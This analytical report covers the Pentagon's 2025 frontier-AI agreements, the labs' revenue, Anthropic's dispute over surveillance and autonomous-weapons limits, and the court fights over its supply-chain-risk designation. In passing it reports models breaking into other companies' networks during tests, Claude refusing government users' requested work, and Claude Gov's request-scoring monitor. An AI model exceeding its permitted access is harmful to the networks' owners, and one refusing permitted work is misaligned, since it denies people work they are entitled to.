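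The matching terms count against the idea that a safety mission, as such, brought a lab more money at signing, but they don't prove that safety made no difference. The Pentagon may have used a standard contract for speed and then ordered more work from some labs than from others, in which case any preference would be hidden in the blacked-out deliverables. Officials may also have settled xAI's terms before the Grok incident. And a lab with no safety work at all might not have qualified.

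Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the clause itself. She told The Intercept that the labs have so far offered little evidence for their risk forecasts and have tended to emphasise dangers that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A lab that warns of an arms race also gives its government a reason to buy its products. Khlaaf pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such firms were fit to help design safeguards.

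Khlaaf argues mainly that labs should not settle questions "with life-or-death consequences", because letting them do so undermines democracy and because a lab that reports on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessors to evaluate those risks. Soon after the 2025 awards, she told DefenseScoop that such assessment has long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She added that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for the four awards, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the size of its operational testing office.

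A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work, but would not say whether anyone had vetted the models beforehand. Testing during a prototype is reasonable if the prototype can do no harm, but Khlaaf argued that this one could. An outsider might extract secret data from a model fine-tuned on it by studying the model's answers, and small errors in routine office work might accumulate until they affected a serious decision.

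The case for consulting the labs is that they have information nobody else can get, such as records of how they trained a model and which tests it failed. They also have access to their unreleased models, and the clause specifically refers to "subsequent near-term frontier AI models". An independent assessor can't test a model that a company hasn't released or hasn't trained yet. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of CDAO's predecessor, told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model should come from both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run its own tests.

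Shanahan's position seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Khlaaf wants. Forecasting what the next model will be able to do is a different job from certifying that the current one is fit for use. The labs have an advantage in forecasting, and their bias does less damage there if officials treat their predictions as one input among several. Officials can also compare forecasts from the four competing labs under contract, although all four would gain from a larger AI budget. The conflict of interest is much more serious in certification, because a lab loses a sale if it finds its own product unfit.

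Under the published wording, the labs provide forecasts but are not the judges of their own systems. Whether that holds in practice depends on how much testing the government can still do. If its test office is too small to check a lab's account, the lab's opinion will tend to decide the matter.

### The agreements beside the labs' revenue

A payment of up to $100 million a year is small for these labs, and it has quickly become smaller relative to their revenue. Labs' sales are usually measured by annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's was $10 billion in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense, so its agreement was worth at most 1 per cent of its annualised revenue at the time of signing.

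By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $100 billion, by the count of the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published that October. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, arrived at a similar total of $105 billion in late August, made up of about $65 billion for Anthropic and a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. The most the two companies could receive under their agreements is $200 million a year between them:

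$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

At that rate of sales, the two companies took in $200 million about every 18 hours. The Pentagon had obligated a total of $4 million to them at signing, or about 21 minutes of revenue.

Later figures lower the share further. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, after other reports had overstated it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) took the $81 billion figure from a filing with the US financial regulator. Together the two companies' revenue comes to about $131 billion. The table compares these amounts. Its Anthropic row uses an estimate that Fortune (2026) attributed to Bloomberg in March, which put the whole $200 million at roughly 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue.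 That implies revenue of about $20 billion.

| Payment | Annualised revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at most $100 million a year | $10 billion (June 2025) | 1% |
| Anthropic, at most $100 million a year | about $20 billion (March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Both labs, at most $200 million a year | about $100 billion (July 2026) | 0.2% |
| Both labs, at most $200 million a year | about $131 billion (October 2026) | 0.15% |
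| Both labs, $4 million obligated at signing | about $100 billion (July 2026) | 0.004% |

Comparing the agreements with the labs' costs shows their scale even more clearly, and costs are relevant because the claim is that labs will need defence money to build superintelligence. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected about half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. That half comes to close to $300 million a day, which is more than the full ceiling of Anthropic's two-year agreement.

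These percentages cover only the labs' prototype agreements, not their other defence income. CDAO also gives military staff access to commercial models through other suppliers' software, including an Army service built by Ask Sage, and some defence users get Anthropic's models through Palantir. Total defence income could be several times the ceiling. But to reach even 5 per cent of $100 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic would need $5 billion a year from the armed forces, 25 times the most their two agreements could pay.

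### What a lab gains besides the money

A company might reasonably accept such small sums partly because it can learn from the briefings and test data described in the contracts what the Pentagon will want to buy next, which is hard for an outsider to find out. The agreements can also help a lab sell to the rest of the government. xAI announced that its products were available for purchase when it announced its award, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Breaking Defense noted that both xAI and OpenAI used their awards to launch new business units for government customers.

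A Pentagon contract also gives a young company credibility with other cautious buyers. A bank or a hospital can't easily judge whether a lab handles confidential data well, and it may be reassured that the armed forces are a customer. This credibility probably mattered more to xAI, days after the Grok incident, than to Google, which had already worked with the Navy and the Air Force. The reassurance may be unwarranted, given how little the Pentagon would say about testing the models before it made the awards.

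Approval for secret work also leaves a lab with few competitors, because only approved software may run on a classified network. Labs had ways onto these networks besides the 2025 agreements, since Google had its own approvals and Claude was already running on them through Palantir. But The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis of tools the Pentagon now uses on those networks. Once staff have built their work around one model, replacing it takes time, even if a rival model is equally good.

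A lab in that position can have far more bargaining power than the size of its contract suggests. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to Anthropic when it signed the agreement. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, during the dispute in February 2026, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

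The government's power over a lab is similarly hard to judge from the payments. Cancelling an agreement worth 0.5 per cent of revenue is a weak threat, and one Anthropic investor told Fortune that it was "really just one contract". Fortune also warned that the company's designation as a supply-chain risk could cause broader fallout, depending on how it was interpreted. Anthropic later warned in its share prospectus that government actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A company with tens of billions of dollars in sales would hardly need to warn investors about losing $100 million a year, so Anthropic was presumably worried about what the government could do to the rest of its business.

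## Anthropic's defence work and the dispute over two restrictions

Anthropic is a better test than Safe Superintelligence of whether a safety mission attracts defence buyers, because it has a product and the Pentagon came to depend on it. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Its main principle is that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the government. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh safety against profit.

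### How Claude reached the classified networks

Anthropic started work on government security approvals in 2023. In June 2024 it offered two Claude models to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. It also let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which its ordinary usage policy did not allow. Anthropic's examples included exposing sabotage campaigns and warning of military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. It kept its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking.

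Anthropic's stated reason at the time was that AI could help elected governments serve their citizens and promote peace and security. Its chief executive later put the case much more strongly, writing of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). If powerful AI is coming whatever one lab does, a lab that fears its misuse has a reason to want elected governments to get it before dictatorships do. Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is probably more than the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, so the company's interest in national security seems not to be purely commercial.

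Anthropic gained access to classified networks through Palantir, whose software the government already used for secret work. In November 2024 Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside its platform, on Amazon's servers. The platform already had Impact Level 6 accreditation, one of the Pentagon's strictest security approvals, which few companies hold. Anthropic could therefore reach users who handle secret data without first building its own accredited system. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had mastered the government's contracting rules had a head start. In April 2025 Anthropic also joined FedStart, a Palantir programme that lets other firms run their software in its approved environment.

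Claude Gov, the set of models for classified work, followed in June 2025. Anthropic said these models had passed the same safety tests as its other models but refused less often when working with classified material. They were also better at reading intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain foreign languages. Refusals meant to stop the public from asking about missile sites would hinder an analyst whose job is to find them. In its complaint, Anthropic adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations, so having the government as a customer did change what the lab built.

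In October, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic also planned to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations, provided a human stayed involved. These customers had previously used Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. So Anthropic had been loosening its rules for well over a year before the Pentagon accused it of obstruction.

### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

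By February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* reports that the armed forces used it through Palantir, which runs the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analysing intelligence and finding targets. Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among its uses.

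The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and later to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran. NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) repeats both reports but says NPR had not confirmed them. The evidence that Claude was used in the war with Iran is stronger. Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* cites two anonymous people familiar with the technology, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped identify and prioritise targets.

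None of these accounts describes Claude launching an attack without a human decision. If they are right, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons still allowed extensive use of Claude in lethal operations.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took charge of its AI work in August 2025 and read the suppliers' contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contained 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He blamed Biden administration officials for signing such terms. They can have signed only the older contracts, because the Pentagon signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, when Hegseth was already in charge.

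That autumn the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its three million staff. According to Anthropic's complaint, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage policy there and permit "all lawful uses". It later extended the demand to every present and future use of Claude.

Hegseth then extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts within 180 days, and to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. According to Defense One (2026), this meant that a use of AI would only have to meet the legal standard that governs military force in general. A use would no longer also have to be acceptable to the supplier, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would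 usually be the first to decide whether it was lawful.

The strategy also set out Hegseth's criteria for buying models. A main one was that the Pentagon could have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Another was "model objectivity", by which he meant answers free of ideological tuning, but the criteria did not include safety. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. In a speech that month, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he dismissed models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He also welcomed xAI's Grok onto GenAI.mil, days after Grok had drawn worldwide criticism for making sexualised fake images of real people.

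### The talks of February 2026

Michael said that during three months of hard negotiation he put hypothetical emergencies to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while soldiers sleep, and only an automated laser can react in time. In another, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic offered an exception for each and suggested that he call whenever he needed another. According to Pirate Wires, Anthropic called this description "patently false", while Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

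The Maduro raid worsened the dispute. Michael said that a senior Anthropic executive asked Palantir how the military had used Claude in the raid, and implied that the company might withdraw the software if it disapproved. Palantir told the Pentagon. Anthropic also denied this account, saying it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who wanted the two sides to reach a deal, told DefenseScoop that she didn't see why a question from the supplier should upset anyone. The technology is new and fails in unpredictable ways, so its maker might reasonably ask what the customer is trying to do with it.

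By mid-February officials were threatening in the press to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either apply that designation or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. On the 26th he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", and offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier.

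On Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth issued the designation 13 minutes after the deadline and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. Anthropic later challenged the designation in court. Breaking Defense quotes Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that Friday night.

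Both sides had conceded more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic says it accepted most of the "all lawful uses" proposal and held out on two points. Michael's 25 pages describe the terms before the talks, and Anthropic's two restrictions are what remained in dispute at the end, so the two accounts do not really conflict.

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the most detailed account of those last points. He sympathises with Anthropic and relies partly on private sources. In his telling, the Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and the ability to override or switch off the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let officials decide that oversight was not appropriate. The Pentagon eventually agreed to drop most uses of the phrase, and thezvi thinks the sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. Anthropic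 also offered to let the Pentagon use Claude on material gathered under the main foreign surveillance law. The Pentagon still insisted on analysing large amounts of public and purchased data about Americans, and Anthropic refused.

The restriction on autonomous weapons got more attention, but the one on surveillance was probably harder to settle. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast interview in which Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system.

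### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's most important argument is that the government, not its suppliers, should set the rules for the armed forces. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the military obeys. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael objects to any company adding its own policies to those laws and regulations. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters have no way to remove a supplier. If a supplier may forbid one lawful use because it dislikes the law, it may forbid others.

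Michael's emergencies also illustrate a practical problem. He could not list in advance every exception that three million people might need over the next 20 years, and nobody can call a supplier while a missile is in the air. He was thinking particularly of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would place some interceptors in space, where no human operator could be present to choose targets. He considered an automatic response there low-risk because the system would be shooting at something coming to hit it.

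A military customer also needs software that keeps working. If a planner builds a raid around Claude and the supplier then withdraws it or adds a new restriction, soldiers may die. Michael said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". He would accept safeguards, but wanted them "tuned for military applications", much as the Pentagon would expect any other product to suit its purpose.

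Officials added that the restrictions were unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (San Mateo Daily Journal, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*). A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued on this basis that Anthropic wanted a contractual veto over matters that law and policy already covered.

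As thezvi notes, American law has no standard definition of "mass domestic surveillance". This is one good explanation for why the Pentagon would not put in writing a promise that required it to give up nothing. A clause containing the term would invite disputes over its meaning, and each dispute would give a private company influence over an intelligence programme.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that the law permits surveillance that used to be impractical. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei wrote that each record may be harmless alone, but that AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population.

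Michael told an audience in February that he wanted an analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images to be able to review 1 million. Agencies could not afford enough people to read all the records they purchased about Americans, and this gave Americans a protection that never appeared in any statute. A gain like the one Michael described would remove that protection if it were applied to those records.

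Michael replied that AI companies are in no position to object, because they buy databases and collect text from the internet on an enormous scale. He also said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry about surveillance, because an AI company, unlike the government, cannot arrest anyone. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), asked an appeals court for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic. Their brief describes how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

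Whether mass surveillance is illegal, as Parnell says, depends on what the term covers. Brad Carson, a former congressman quoted by thezvi, says intelligence agencies can lawfully use commercial databases to analyse Americans, and may not even count this as surveillance. If thezvi is right, the Pentagon wanted permission for this kind of analysis in the final talks. Anthropic has the stronger argument on this point because existing law did not already contain the limit it was asking for.

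The argument about weapons is mainly technical. Models like Claude sample their answers from probabilities, so they can answer the same question in different ways, and they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Anthropic says in its complaint that it never trained or tested Claude for lethal use without human oversight. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, may prove critical to national defence, but he objects to relying on today's models for them. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

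The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing, and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could argue that its own rules already deal with unreliable weapons. But the executive can rewrite the directive without Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a presidential memorandum later in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational testing office. Anyone who doubted that the rules would last had a reason to want them in a contract too.

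The emergencies Michael describes are a strong argument for defences that fire without human approval, but they don't show that a general-purpose language model should control the firing, which is the use Anthropic called unreliable. If Michael is right that Anthropic offered exceptions for both the drones and the missile, the company was more flexible than its public position implied.

His worry about a supplier interfering in an operation deserves more weight. Amodei says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the military's use of Claude case by case. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April 2026 court filing in which the company said it had no "kill switch" and could not see what Claude was doing once the military had installed it. This does not fully fit thezvi's account, in which Claude Gov came with filters that could flag or block requests and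 with Anthropic engineers who could monitor them. Perhaps those engineers worked inside the government's systems and could not report back to the company. Either way, a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it installs a model, as Anthropic pointed out, and thezvi knew of no complaint that Claude Gov had wrongly refused anything.

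The Pentagon is right that no supplier should approve military operations one at a time. A fixed restriction that both sides know in advance is much less of a threat, because a commander can plan around it and use a different product for the forbidden task. Three competitors were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic lapse and bought from them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, wrote that "everyone loses in the end" from making a target of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

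### Why the Pentagon came to rely on Anthropic

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir is the best explanation for its early lead. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the same ceiling, but in early 2026 their models were not yet running on classified systems. Metz attributes the difference to the Palantir partnership. Michael, the official in charge of AI, said he had not realised how much the Pentagon relied on Claude, and another Fortune (2026) article describes this discovery as a shock that led to the break. If he was surprised, the dependence had probably grown through Palantir's existing contracts, without a decision by senior officials that Anthropic was the best lab to rely on.

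In its announcement, Palantir gave a commercial reason for wanting Claude. An American insurer had used Claude and Palantir's software to cut a two-week process to three hours. Only Anthropic's head of sales mentioned "responsible AI" in the announcement. Amazon also stood to gain, since it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and supplied the cloud service.

The Pentagon seems to have kept using Claude because of its ability. Hegseth told Amodei that it had "exquisite capabilities", and another official said the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Both quotations come from Anthropic's complaint, and its lawyers naturally chose flattering ones, but officials had little reason to praise a company they were threatening unless they meant it. Some of Claude's ability may have come from Anthropic's head start. The official who told Axios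 that rivals were behind meant in specialised government uses, and Anthropic had spent longer than its rivals adapting a model to those uses.

There is hardly any evidence that officials bought Claude because of Anthropic's safety mission. Safety work may have helped indirectly, by making the model more dependable or by reassuring the people who grant security approvals. But no official in this dispute gave it as a reason for buying, and the one who spoke to Axios called Anthropic the most "ideological" of the labs about the dangers of AI. Anthropic eventually lost the customer because of its mission, at least in the sense that it defended both restrictions as part of its founding purpose.

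Anthropic's mission may have influenced its own decisions more than those of its government buyers. Its belief that democracies should lead in powerful AI gave it a reason to start spending money on government approvals in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military uses, and later to adapt a model for classified work. A safety-minded lab may therefore do more defence work because it seeks that work out, even if defence ministries don't care about safety.

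## The supply-chain-risk designation and the courts

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the US government shut out a supplier whose products someone might use for sabotage or spying. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

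Congress wrote the older law mainly with foreign adversaries in mind. Warren told Hegseth that the label had historically been for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and quoted a news report that no American company had received it before. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) likewise describes the usual targets as companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

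### What the two laws require

The older law is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces it to Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding troops. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

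Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence. The secretary may then keep the supplier out of work on national security systems, including as a subcontractor. He may not exclude it from work for other agencies or forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business with it.

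The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls it rarely used. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sets out the law's terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). An agency head may act against the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered information technology. Here too, the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available.

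| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the law protects | national security systems | covered information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | not required by the statute | required first, unless national security is urgent |
| Court that ruled on Anthropic | federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | unlawful (27 August 2026) | upheld (25 September 2026) |

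Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress sent challenges under section 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit.

Neither law stops private customers from using Claude. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers under the section 3252 designation. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

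### February announcement, March letters

On Friday 27 February, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the same post he barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with the company, which went far beyond what either law allows. The formal documents followed in March, so some sources date the designation to February and others to March.

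The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, dated his four-page memo on the risk 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March. That date appears for section 4713 in a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and for section 3252 in the California order. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says that one determination dated 3 March did not reach it until the 19th, ten days after it had sued.

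Accounts also differ on the date of the order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems within 180 days. The California court gives 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals opinion, gives 6 March.

For most purposes, 3 March is the better date for the designation itself. Rita Lin, the California judge, said it was "a close call" whether the February post was already a final decision that a court could review, and found that she did not have to settle it. But she held that the post's ban on contractors took effect immediately.

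### The California ruling

Lin had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its powers under section 3252. She reviewed the designation, Hegseth's post and President Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's technology. She suspended all three on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated that response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

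Lin determined the motive from officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before that, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

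Officials also behaved as if they did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, according to press reports that Lin cites.

The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have stopped negotiating if the company's speech had been the problem. The timing doesn't show which was the reason, because Anthropic refused the term and published its reasons on the same day. The memo is better evidence, because Michael had no need to list press coverage among the things that made the company dangerous if the contract term was the only problem.

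Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to due process by giving it no warning and no chance to answer. She thought a warning might have changed the outcome, because the memo rested on a mistake about Claude that Anthropic could have corrected.

The designation failed under section 3252 as well. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had asserted that milder measures would not work, but the record contained no discussion of them. The regulations required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with the company.

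Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had taken part. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic and left it free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

The evidence in this case also shows why Anthropic fought so hard over such a small customer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. This estimate assumes that agencies and contractors would have obeyed Hegseth's post in full. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a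 rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges, quoted by MeriTalk, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts, while Lin's injunction protected its business with other agencies.

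On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The court had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough support for its finding that Claude posed a risk under section 4713, and whether the exclusion violated the Constitution.

The majority found "ample support" in three facts. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from performing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work that government users requested. And a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

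Lin's account of the evidence makes the second and third facts look weaker. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited to her came from a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. A judge who defers to the military could still reasonably say that commanders should not have to wait for such an assurance.

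On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term officials considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that prompt notice after the decision, with a fair opportunity to contest it, was enough for due process. The court denied Anthropic's petitions, so the exclusion stayed in force.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She also thought the Pentagon had failed to support its claims. Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Their remarks suggest that the judges disagreed about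 what kind of risk the law covers, with Henderson looking for a supplier who meant harm and her colleagues concerned about a product that might fail.

The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. A company that argues openly about its contract is hard to describe as "an adversary", but it is plainly "any person". Lin also reviewed Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which were much harder to defend than the exclusion alone. The constitutional findings are more difficult to reconcile, because the two courts looked at the same events and gave different accounts of why the Pentagon acted.

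The disagreement about notice is especially awkward for the majority. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had ruled that the Pentagon should have warned a company called Hesai before listing it as a "Chinese military company", and Lin relied on that decision. Section 4713 allows an agency to act before giving notice when national security is urgent. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it is hard to see why it needed to skip a short warning. The best answer is probably that the military can stop signing new contracts immediately but needs months to replace software that people already depend on.

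On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

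### Influence over a model as a security risk

The majority's first fact matters beyond this case because every lab shapes what its models will do. The opinion describes how Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as calling it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

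Michael had at first described a more dramatic danger. His memo said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered with detailed declarations from two executives, and the government offered no evidence against them. Besides restating that Anthropic has no kill switch and cannot see how the military uses an installed model, the declarations set out several other limits, which the Northern District of California summarises:

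- An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it or update it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone may use it.
- Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
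- The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

This account is better evidence than thezvi's report of filters that could block requests, because the government did not dispute it in court despite having good reason to do so.

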